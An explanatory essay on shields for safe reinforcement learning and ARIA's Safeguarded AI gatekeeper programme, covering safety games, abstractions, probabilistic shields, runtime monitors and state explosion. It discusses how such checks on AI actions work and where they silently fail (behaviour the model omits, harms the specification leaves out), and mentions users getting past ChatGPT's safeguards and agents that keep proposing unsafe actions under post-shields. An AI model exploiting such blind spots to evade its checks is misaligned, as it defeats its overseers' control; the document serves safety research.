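# Whether abstraction-based shields can scale into gatekeepers for general-purpose AI agents

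## What a shield is and how it is computed from an abstraction

A shield is software that sits between an agent (any program that chooses actions) and the world those actions affect. Before an action takes effect, the shield looks it up in a model of how the world responds, and blocks it if safety could no longer be maintained afterwards. The idea comes from formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to verify properties of hardware and software. Shields have so far been used mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent may well try a dangerous action, such as driving off a cliff, and a penalty can discourage that action only after the agent has tried it. A shield blocks the action beforehand and leaves the rest of the learning unchanged.

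Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond to a continuing stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the first applications were computer games, and robots and self-driving cars came only recently. In these problems, a modest number of variables, such as positions and speeds, determines whether something bad happens. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, above all the Safeguarded AI programme of the British research agency ARIA, called for a similar component, a "gatekeeper", in front of far more general AI. Whether shields can work for such general AI depends on what a shield guarantees and the conditions under which that guarantee holds.

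### World models and specifications

A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action. A world model is a mathematical or learned description of how the state changes after each action. Researchers usually write it as a Markov decision process (MDP): a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a map of square cells. In a south-west wind, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability p and one cell north-east with probability 1 − p. From one of the cells, drifting north-east takes the drone into a building.

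A safety specification states precisely which states or histories are acceptable. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because any violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples for a water tank. "The level never falls below 1 litre" concerns single states, while "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" concerns histories, so checking it takes some memory. The standard method is to translate such a rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the history step by step and enters an error state when the rule is broken, and to add the automaton's state to the state of the world. Every safety specification then has the form "never enter a bad state".

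"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property in this sense, because no finite flight can prove it false. A shield can help with such goals only indirectly, for instance by blocking any action that would leave the drone without enough battery to get there.

The shield's model can be much less detailed than the agent's. The temperature and the delivery address affect the drone's reward but not whether it collides with anything, so the shield's model leaves them out. It often omits probabilities too, and lists only what could happen after each action. Both simplifications produce an abstraction, which is a smaller model whose states each stand for many states of the original.

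### Cutting the state space into cells

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physical system has infinitely many states, and in general no algorithm can compute a shield over them directly. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe the common remedy. Lay a grid over the state space and treat each cell as one state. Then, for each action, draw an arrow from a cell to every cell that the system could reach from it in one step. Writing $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ for the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$, the rule for drawing an arrow from $C$ to $C'$ is

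$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \text{some state } s \in C \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap C' \neq \emptyset.$$

The grid has an arrow from cell C to cell C′ if the system can move to C′ from at least one point in C. The grid therefore contains every path the real system can take, plus some it cannot, because there may be arrows from C to C′ and from C′ to C″ even though no single trajectory makes both trips. This over-approximation is deliberate. An abstraction that includes every behaviour of the real system is sound, which means that whatever is safe in the abstraction is safe in the real system. However, an action that is harmless in reality can look dangerous on the grid because of a path that never occurs.

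How many safe states are counted as unsafe depends on how well the grid fits the motion. Brorholt and colleagues consider a point that circles the origin, with a disc-shaped obstacle centered there. Any trajectory that starts outside the obstacle misses it. But on a square grid with cells of width 1, each cell near the obstacle contains some point that moves into a cell touching it, and the cells further out contain points that move into those. After a few rounds of this reasoning, every cell on the map counts as unsafe. Polar coordinates avoid the problem because the radius stays constant along each trajectory, so no cell leads to one closer to the origin. For a bouncing ball that a controller must keep in motion, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650. In both cases, someone who knew the physics chose the coordinates.

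Drawing the arrows is hard because it requires working out where the system can go from every state in a cell. On the bouncing ball, a method with guaranteed coverage took 41 hours, while one that samples points from each cell took 19 minutes. But sampling tries only finitely many starting points, so it could miss an arrow, which would make the abstraction unsound.

### The safety game

The next step is to treat safety in the finite abstraction as a two-player game. The agent picks an action, then an imaginary opponent, representing everything the agent does not control, picks any outcome the arrows allow. The agent wins if play continues forever without reaching a bad state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win however the opponent plays.

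To find it, start with $W_0$, the set of all cells that lie entirely within the specification. Then delete every cell in which each available action gives the opponent some way out of the set:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, C \in W_i \mid \text{for some action } a,\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \text{ implies } C' \in W_i \,\}.$$

Each round of deletions may leave other cells without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats until a round deletes nothing. It must stop because there are finitely many cells, and a program that works backwards from the bad states can finish in time proportional to the size of the graph. The remaining cells form the winning region $W$. The shield allows an action in a cell exactly when every arrow for that action ends inside $W$.

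Every cell in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent in the region whatever the opponent does, because the procedure deletes any cell without one. By induction, an agent that starts in the region and takes only allowed actions always stays inside and always has an allowed action available.

A simple example is a car driving straight at a wall. The gap to the wall runs from 0 to 6 and the speed from 0 to 2. Each action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and then the gap falls by the new speed. The car crashes when the gap is 0 or less. That leaves 18 non-crash states, written as (gap, speed).

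In state (1, 2), the car has not hit anything, but every action leads to a crash. Braking lowers its speed to 1 and the gap to 0, and holding its speed is worse. The first round therefore deletes this state. The second round would delete any state whose actions all lead to a crash or to (1, 2), but there are none, because a car in (2, 2) can brake to (1, 1), a car in (3, 2) can brake to (2, 1), and a car in (1, 1) can stop. The procedure ends with 17 of the 18 states in the winning region, and the shield allows the following.

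| Gap | At speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | brake | nothing (lost) |
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 to 6 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |

In the gap 3 row, the shield blocks accelerating from (3, 1) and holding speed at (3, 2). Both actions lead to (1, 2), where the car has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Across the 17 winning states, the shield blocks seven actions. The other five make the car hit the wall immediately, so a simple rule that checked only the next state would catch them but miss the two at gap 3.

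A coarser abstraction can reduce a shield's permissiveness, which is how many of the truly safe actions it allows. Suppose the car model records the gap only in pairs, 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, so that nine cells replace eighteen states. Braking from gap 1–2 at speed 2 leads to a gap of 0 or 1. Since 0 is possible, the shield must treat the whole cell as unsafe, including the state (2, 2), from which the real car could still have stopped. The shield is as safe as before, but it now blocks accelerating from (4, 1), and a car that starts more than 2 from the wall never gets closer than 2. If all six gaps are merged into a single cell, the shield never lets a stationary car start.

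Alshiekh and colleagues work through a more realistic case, a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Combining this specification with the abstraction of the tank gives a game of 602 states. Solving the game produces a shield with two thresholds that were not written into the specification. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with nothing draining out. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain out during the three seconds the valve must stay closed.

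The same paper proves that its shields interfere as little as possible, given the distinctions the abstraction preserves. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action leaves a non-zero chance of a violation, whatever the agent does later. The agent's actual environment may be different, so a blocked action may be safe there. This is why the paired-up car shield counts as minimally interfering even though it blocks safe actions.

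### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, such as "brake" and "hold" when the car is in (3, 1). A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen. If the agent picks "accelerate" in that state, the shield sends the car a safe action instead. Both shields use the same winning region and give the same guarantee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert either into the other. The pre-shield's list consists of the actions the post-shield would leave unchanged, and the post-shield replaces any action that is not on that list.

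A pre-shield needs an agent that can take a list of forbidden actions as input, and several standard learning algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that is already trained and whose developers never planned for a shield. Its weakness is that, in the basic construction, it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, fixed in advance, which may have nothing to do with what the agent was trying to achieve. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions so that the shield can choose the first safe one.

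Post-shields also complicate learning. When the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the training algorithm has to decide how to reward the proposal. It can penalize the proposed action, or it can give it the reward that the substitute earned, in which case the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it is never penalized for them. Neither method guarantees that the trained agent is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

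A shield need not slow the agent's learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages in a grid world while a second drone flew nearby. They designed the shield to treat the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never had a collision, during training or afterwards, and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone. They warn that a shield can also hinder learning, because an agent that never sees a dangerous state may understand its task less well.

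### Shields that accept some risk

The safety game treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a likely one. Suppose the road may be icy, so the model includes the possibility that braking leaves the car's speed unchanged. The opponent can pick that outcome every time, in which case a moving car never stops. All twelve states with speed 1 or 2 therefore drop out of the winning region, and the shield lets a parked car only stay parked. Any system whose brakes, sensors or motors occasionally fail has this problem.

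Probabilistic shields put the probabilities back. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a version whose conference paper is *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). For each action $a$ in a state, a program called a model checker computes $v(a)$, the lowest probability of a violation that is still achievable after $a$, on the assumption that the agent plays as safely as it can from then on. The shield compares this with the safest action available and allows $a$ when

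$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a').$$

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all of them. With δ = 0.5 the agent may take an action up to twice as risky as the safest one. Because the shield judges each action relative to the safest one available, it always allows at least one, even in a state where every option is bad.

They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, learning the ghosts' behavior from observation and computing the risk ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of training games without a shield and 84% with one. With two ghosts, the shield raised the share from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shielded agent scored much better than the unshielded one, but neither won a game, because looking ten steps ahead does not stop the ghosts from slowly encircling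 Pac-Man.

These shields do not bound the probability that something bad ever happens, because they calculate each action's risk as if the agent will play safely afterwards, but do not make it do so. Könighofer and colleagues give an example for the variant that uses an absolute threshold. An agent takes four steps. At each one, action A is free of risk and action B has a 10% chance of disaster, and the specification tolerates a total risk of 10%. The shield allows B at the first step, since playing A from then on keeps the total at 10%. If the agent survives, the shield allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge in their original paper that "a sequence of bad choices" can violate the specification with high probability.

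Heck and colleagues proved that the difficulty is not limited to one definition. When the tolerated probability is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. For any tolerated probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave safe policies unchanged. In their five-state counterexample, a coin toss sends the agent into the left room or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a fatal door, and the specification tolerates a 50% chance of death. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. If the agent is in the left room and tries to take the fatal door, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot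 observe.

There are several repairs, each with a drawback. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about every path not taken. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as the classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best, blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, and no longer guarantees the bound. Between the two are saturated shields, which commit in advance to which risks they will tolerate, such as the fatal door on the left but never on the right, and which cannot be relaxed further without losing safety. Heck and colleagues work towards such a shield by adding histories and choices from the agent's logs one at a time and rechecking the total risk after each. A permissive shield can require a great many logged cases.

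In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a risk budget to the state, which starts at the tolerated probability. With every action, the agent must also declare a budget for each state that may follow. The probability-weighted average of those budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To keep the option of taking the fatal door on the left, it must give the left room a budget of 1, which leaves 0 for the right. The agent declares both budgets before the coin lands, which supplies the missing information about the other room. The researchers prove that every policy based on the current state and budget stays within the tolerated probability, both during and after training, provided that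 the probabilities governing safety are known.

### The guarantee and its premises

That proviso has a counterpart in every shield, and the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues puts it in plain view. Their game runs two automata side by side. One tracks the specification, with states $Q$ of which those in $F$ are safe. The other tracks the abstraction, with states $Q_M$, and it leaves its own safe set $F_M$ when the world does something that the abstraction excludes. The positions that count as safe for the agent are

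$$(F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

The agent wins if the specification holds or if the world has departed from the model, even if the specification is then violated. The water-tank game merges all positions where the world has departed from the model into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. If a faulty valve lets in 5 litres a second and the tank overflows, that still counts as a win.

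Without this rule, the opponent could win every game by breaking the model's rules, and no shield would exist. But the rule also means that a correctly synthesised shield guarantees nothing about behaviour outside the model. In the merged construction, the shield even stops blocking actions there, because every action from the paradise state leads back to it. Könighofer and colleagues sensibly advise designers to add a separate fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or permitting only the safest available action, but the theorem does not cover this fallback.

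So the guarantee is a conditional. Suppose that:

- There is a sound abstraction, one that includes every behaviour of the world model, and it is small enough for a computer to solve the game. The number of states tends to multiply with each variable the model describes.
- The world model holds. Whatever can happen in reality and bears on safety is among the things the model allows, including when the model was learned from data and carries the errors of that data.
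- The shield can check each action before it takes effect, which requires knowing what the action is in the model's terms. "Accelerate" has an entry in the car's table.
- The specification covers the harms that matter. A shield that keeps the car off the wall does nothing for a pedestrian whom the specification leaves out.
- There is a safe alternative whenever the shield blocks something. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term realizability for this property, that the shield can produce a safe action in every state, and proves that designers can verify it even for shields with memory.

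Then an agent that starts in the winning region never violates the specification, no matter how it got its policy or what it tries to do. With a probabilistic shield of the stricter kind, the chance of a violation stays below the tolerated level.

The last clause about the agent makes shields attractive for AI that nobody fully understands. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so a neural network with billions of parameters is no harder to shield than a program that picks actions at random, as long as both act through the same few actions in the same small world. The difficulty lies in satisfying the premises, and some failures are easier to notice than others. If the game is too large to solve, the computation doesn't finish, and if no safe alternative exists, the synthesis returns an empty result. But if the model omits a behaviour or the specification omits a harm,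 the shield runs normally and lets the action through.

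## What a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI is meant to do

In 2024 ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple. In its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described a gatekeeper as an AI whose job is to understand what another, autonomous AI would do in the real world and to keep that AI within agreed safety limits for a given application. Dalrymple also uses the word for a safeguard that checks proofs and for the whole process of producing a safe system. In all three uses, the AI system may operate only once a trusted program has checked a proof that it meets a safety specification.

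Dalrymple wanted proofs because he thought tests could not do the job. Developers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mainly by running a fixed set of questions and counting the unsafe answers, or by asking skilled users to provoke unsafe answers. Either method can reveal a problem. Neither can show that there is none, because users will go on to try prompts that no tester thought of. Dalrymple wanted a statement about every plausible situation instead:

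$$\text{for all } C \in I: \quad \Pr(\text{something unsafe happens} \mid \text{the AI system starts in } C) \le p.$$

Here $I$ is an infinite set of starting conditions. The chance that the system goes on to cause something unsafe is at most $p$ for every condition in $I$.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of proposals that includes the gatekeeper. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. That model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. A shield's abstraction must be sound in the same way.

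Without a world model, a verifier can only check how the AI's outputs depend on its inputs. It could confirm that changing a few pixels never changes an image classifier's answer, but not that nobody gets hurt. "Safety" here means whatever matters most about a system's behaviour, which is broader than its meaning in formal methods.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for inputs that make the system fail are levels 4 and 5. At level 6, a test would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, though nobody knows how far it has got. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives a proof short enough for people to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A classical shield reaches level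 9 because it brings the probability of failure down to zero relative to its model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue from experience against relying on tests. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. The comparison with bridges holds only if an AI's surroundings can be described by a theory as good as the one engineers have for loads and steel. Skeptics doubt that they can. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

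The framework places no conditions on how developers built the AI or on whether anyone understands its inner workings, and shields are attractive for the same reason. It is also meant to cover very different tasks. One example is translating programs from C into Rust, where the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Others are a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans" and a "climate agent" that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging the ecosystem. Engineers know how to write the world model for the translation task, but the climate agent's world model would have to describe the climate and the ecosystem under interventions that nobody has tried.

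### The workflow in ARIA's thesis

Dalrymple's workflow trains copies of a single pretrained frontier model for different jobs. Some copies help people write the world model and the specification. They extract mathematical models from scientific papers, conjecture them from data, discuss them with scientists, and help groups of stakeholders work out which risks they would accept. Each copy submits its suggestions as patches to a shared repository, and humans review every patch. Dalrymple would limit these copies to roughly human-level ability.

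Another copy searches for proofs, and yet another is trained to become the autonomous system. The training loop resembles reinforcement learning but aims for a network that is easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation where the network violates the specification, the loop can add that situation to the training data. These copies are allowed to be far more capable than any human because nobody has to trust them.

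The proof search must produce a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. For a car driving at a wall, for example, the certificate is the list of 17 winning states and their allowed actions. Finding the list takes rounds of deletion, but a checker needs only one pass to confirm that no state on it is a crash, that every state has an allowed action, and that every allowed action leads to another state on the list. For continuous systems, Dalrymple's list of certificates includes the barrier certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function of the state that is negative at every starting state, is positive at every bad state, and never increases as the system moves, so no path can lead from a starting state to a bad one.

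The checker is a small program that humans have formally verified. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that it can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code. People therefore have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof or the AI that the proof is about. If the checker accepts the proof, and stakeholders judge that the benefits exceed the risks, the developers deploy the system.

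AI progress has helped this part of the plan most. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. Given only the specification, off-the-shelf language models wrote a program with a checked proof for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. But in those tasks someone had already written the specification, and the only "world" the proof had to cover was a computer program.

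### A bound on the harm that the AI adds

Dalrymple gives an example of what a specification might look like. Slightly simplified, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\,\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}(v \mid \text{AI acts}, \omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v \mid \text{AI does nothing}, \omega)\,\big] < 10^{-4}.$$

The symbol $\omega$ stands for everything the designers do not know, such as the weather and which machines will break down. For each $\omega$, the world model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The bracketed expression counts as 1 if at least one person $v$ comes to harm in the first run but not the second, and as 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability that the AI harms somebody who would otherwise be unharmed, which must stay below 1 in 10,000.

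Suppose an AI runs a power grid and the model contains 100,000 equally likely futures. People are harmed under the AI's control in 300 of them, but in 295 of those the same people would have been harmed anyway. Only the other five count, so the probability is 0.00005 and the AI passes. Another AI might save hundreds of lives in most futures but, in 20 of them, harm one person who would otherwise have been safe. It would fail, because the formula doesn't count harm prevented. The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the grid collapses whenever nobody controls it, many of the people the AI hurts would have been harmed anyway, so the bound becomes easy to meet.

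The bound applies to one deployment over the period the model describes. If 10,000 independent deployments each had the highest probability of harm the bound allows, the chance that at least one harmed somebody would be about 63%.

An ordinary shield could not enforce this specification as it stands, because a shield tracks only one history and the specification compares that history with what would have happened had the AI done nothing. The designer would have to build the comparison into the shield's model or use a cruder rule about observable states, such as keeping the grid's frequency within fixed limits.

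### Checking a system once or checking every action

In the main version of Dalrymple's workflow, the check takes place before deployment and covers the whole AI system. The proof has to cover everything the neural network might do in any situation the model allows. The workflow therefore includes special training to make the network verifiable, even though the wider framework does not restrict how developers produce the AI. The proof applies only to that specific network, so retraining it requires a new proof.

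Dalrymple lists runtime checking as an alternative. Before each action, a fast verifier must certify that a backup controller, a simple controller already shown to be safe, could very likely return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier rejects the action or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The guarantee follows by induction, much as it does for a shield, because every step begins with a backup that can very likely restore safety. This approach requires no proof about the main AI, but the verifier has to produce a new certificate in the time between two actions. In a later revision of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), he adds that this is particularly useful when checking every case in advance would take exponential computation.

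Runtime checks have a second use in both versions. Even if a proof covers the whole system, a monitor can compare incoming sensor data with the world model and raise an alarm when they disagree, which the basic shield cannot do.

| | Shield | Gatekeeper before deployment | Gatekeeper at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the model | Engineers, sometimes with parts learned from data | AI models and human experts, with human review of every change | The same |
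| What the proof covers | Every allowed action keeps the agent in the winning region | This AI system violates the specification with probability at most p | After this action, the backup controller can very likely still restore safety |
| When the check happens | A computer solves the game in advance, and the shield looks up each action | Once, before deployment | Before every action |
| How general the agent is | Any agent that acts through the model's fixed list of actions | One trained system for one application | Any system whose actions the verifier can model, within one application |
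| What happens on rejection | The agent gets a safe substitute or chooses from a list of safe actions | The developers do not deploy the system and can retrain it | The backup controller takes over |

The runtime gatekeeper is similar to a shield except for its model. A shield's designer picks a model small enough for a computer to solve completely. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that allows infinitely many states and lets experts from different fields connect their models. In his example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for electricity in a model of the power grid, whereas the designer of a shield for the grid would leave the epidemic out.

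### What the thesis says about shields

Dalrymple considered shields for this workflow as a way to use the verifier during training. He wanted the verifier to be differentiable, so that the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in the network would alter the verdict and adjust the network accordingly. The verifier would also have to be sound, and fast enough for real-time use. He wrote that combining all three properties "may not be tractable for nontrivial world-models", although a breakthrough would be exciting. In the meantime, he thought existing shields might help with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards or penalties to steer an agent's learning.

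This doubt is narrower than it may seem, because a shield that looks up actions in a solved safety game is sound and fast, and gives up only differentiability. But the lookup is fast only after someone has solved the game, and Dalrymple's remark gives no reason to think anyone could solve it for the models he had in mind.

The caveat does not appear in Dalrymple's revised thesis, which gives shielding a more modest task. Once a verifier exists, developers can make training more efficient by using it to skip actions it would reject. He cites the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues as an example, but he does not treat a shield as the gatekeeper itself in either version. This use does not need a differentiable verifier, so the revision avoids the difficulty without solving it. The revision also relaxes the standard of proof by accepting estimates that are guaranteed to become correct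 only with unlimited computation, provided that an adversarial search for worst cases accompanies them.

### A general workflow for narrow agents

By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration of a gatekeeper "in at least one narrow domain", such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain, optimising clinical trials or allocating capacity in a 5G network. The programme did not promise a gatekeeper for an assistant that can do anything. Under his criteria for choosing the domain, scientists should already understand the phenomenon in principle and be able to measure it, small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable, and the main difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Much of what people ask a general-purpose assistant to do, such as negotiating by email, would fail at least one of these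 criteria.

The generality was supposed to come from the workflow. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for the programme's first applications call, describes the aim as a general-purpose workflow "for producing domain-specific AI agents or decision-support tools". Each new application would get its own world model, specification and proof, and AI would make these easy enough to produce in large numbers. Dalrymple hoped that, in the years after the programme, this would become a "universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI.

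Dalrymple also wanted a successful demonstration to help persuade the major players that an agreement to restrict themselves to AI systems with guarantees was within reach. In a simple model in the thesis, two players each choose between this restraint and racing ahead with AI. If restraint lasts too long or gives up too much of AI's economic value, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dalrymple calculated that if restraint lasts less than about 15 years and preserves more than about 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, each player prefers restraint as long as the other chooses it too.

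### What became of the programme

ARIA began by funding theory and preparing for applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects contains 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for world models and specifications. For applications, ARIA set aside £5.4 million for a first phase, in which teams would gather requirements and data, and planned to spend £8.4 million on a second. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part in the first phase. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

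The largest single award, £18 million, was to go to a non-profit organisation that would develop AI to write world models, find proofs and train verifiable systems. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He said that many of the abilities the award was meant to fund would soon arrive "by default", and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. ARIA moved the money to the software toolkit for writing models and checking proofs, and said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

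In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications in grids, supply chains and other physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a different reason. The applications were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carries far less risk than giving people open access to a general-purpose chat model. But AI advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and this refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for harm as well as good, might not become openly available. Deploying a dangerous model in a safer way does little to contain it if anyone can also get the model by other means.

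Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". She redirects the programme towards making society more resilient by using AI to produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems. As in the original idea, specifications may bound harm relative to an AI that does nothing, and one possible application combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Her one technical doubt is that finding an exact, closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and she proposes that AI learn certificates for such systems instead.

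ARIA cancelled two parts of the programme because of the pace of AI progress, the open availability of powerful models, and international politics. It did not cite a finding that gatekeepers are technically impossible, but the programme has not shown that they are possible either. The cancelled parts would have trained a verifiable AI system and put one to work in a physical setting.

The first of the remaining applications is cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million until the programme ends in late 2027. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles: six weeks to build a piece of software and prove it secure, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to choose the next target. ARIA included the attackers because a proof rules out only bugs that violate the specification, which may be incomplete. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying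 the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

ARIA expects formal methods to work well here because the world to be modelled is code running on hardware, which an attacker can reach only by sending it data. It calls this attack surface bounded and, in principle, fully describable. It bounds the surface by excluding phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels.

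The projects range from "containing AI agents" to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Containment is likely to involve one of the call's stated goals, "provably secure isolation boundaries", which limit the damage when an attacker gets into part of a system. For an AI agent, this would mean proving that the software around it prevents it from, for example, reading files or opening network connections that its operators have forbidden. The world model for such a proof describes the computer but not the people and institutions beyond it. If the operators let the agent send emails, the boundaries will not stop a harmful one, whereas a gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple described would have had to predict the email's effects.

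## How the abstraction grows with the world it describes

Predicting what an email will do takes a much larger model than monitoring the files on a computer. The size of a model grows far faster than the number of things in it. The car that drives at a wall has 21 states, including crashes, because there are seven possible gaps and three possible speeds. Ten such cars have $21^{10}$ joint states, about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. Storing one bit per state, to mark it as safe or lost, would take two terabytes. A hundred files, each changed or unchanged, have $2^{100}$ joint states, about $10^{30}$. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to examine them all.

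The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. It also affects continuous systems, because a grid with $k$ cells along each of $d$ dimensions has $k^d$ cells. With 100 cells per dimension, two dimensions give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

The ten cars do not always need the joint model, however. If each drives on its own road towards its own wall, no car can affect another, so ten separate shields with 210 states in total protect them as well as a joint shield with 17 trillion. This no longer holds when the cars share a road. Most attempts to reduce state explosion look for a similar separation in systems whose parts do interact.

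### Fine cells and coarse cells

Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by $2^d$, which is 4 in two dimensions and about a thousand in ten. Coarser cells require less computation, but they add paths that the real system cannot take. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) gives a small example. The state is a number between 0 and 1, each step squares it, and the grid has five equal cells. Squaring the numbers between 0.6 and 0.8 gives numbers between 0.36 and 0.64, so that cell has transitions to three cells, including itself. The actual state drops below 0.6 within two steps, but on the grid it can stay in its cell forever. If a specification forbade staying above 0.6 for ten steps, every start in this cell would count as unsafe on the grid, though all of them are safe.

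*Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes how error accumulates with each step of the abstraction, so as paths get longer, more of them are spurious, meaning they could never happen in reality. Shields are especially sensitive to this because they have to keep the system safe forever.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer proved that no clever choice of cells avoids the trade-off altogether. They treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression. The cell in which the system starts is the compressed message, and decoding it yields all the paths that the abstraction allows from there. The error is the squared distance between the real path and the most distant of those paths, averaged over time and over starting points. For paths of a given length, an abstraction of an $n$-dimensional system with average error $D$ needs at least

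$$N \ge \left(\frac{c}{D}\right)^{n/2}$$

cells, where $c$ depends on the system and the length of the paths. For a fixed accuracy, the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

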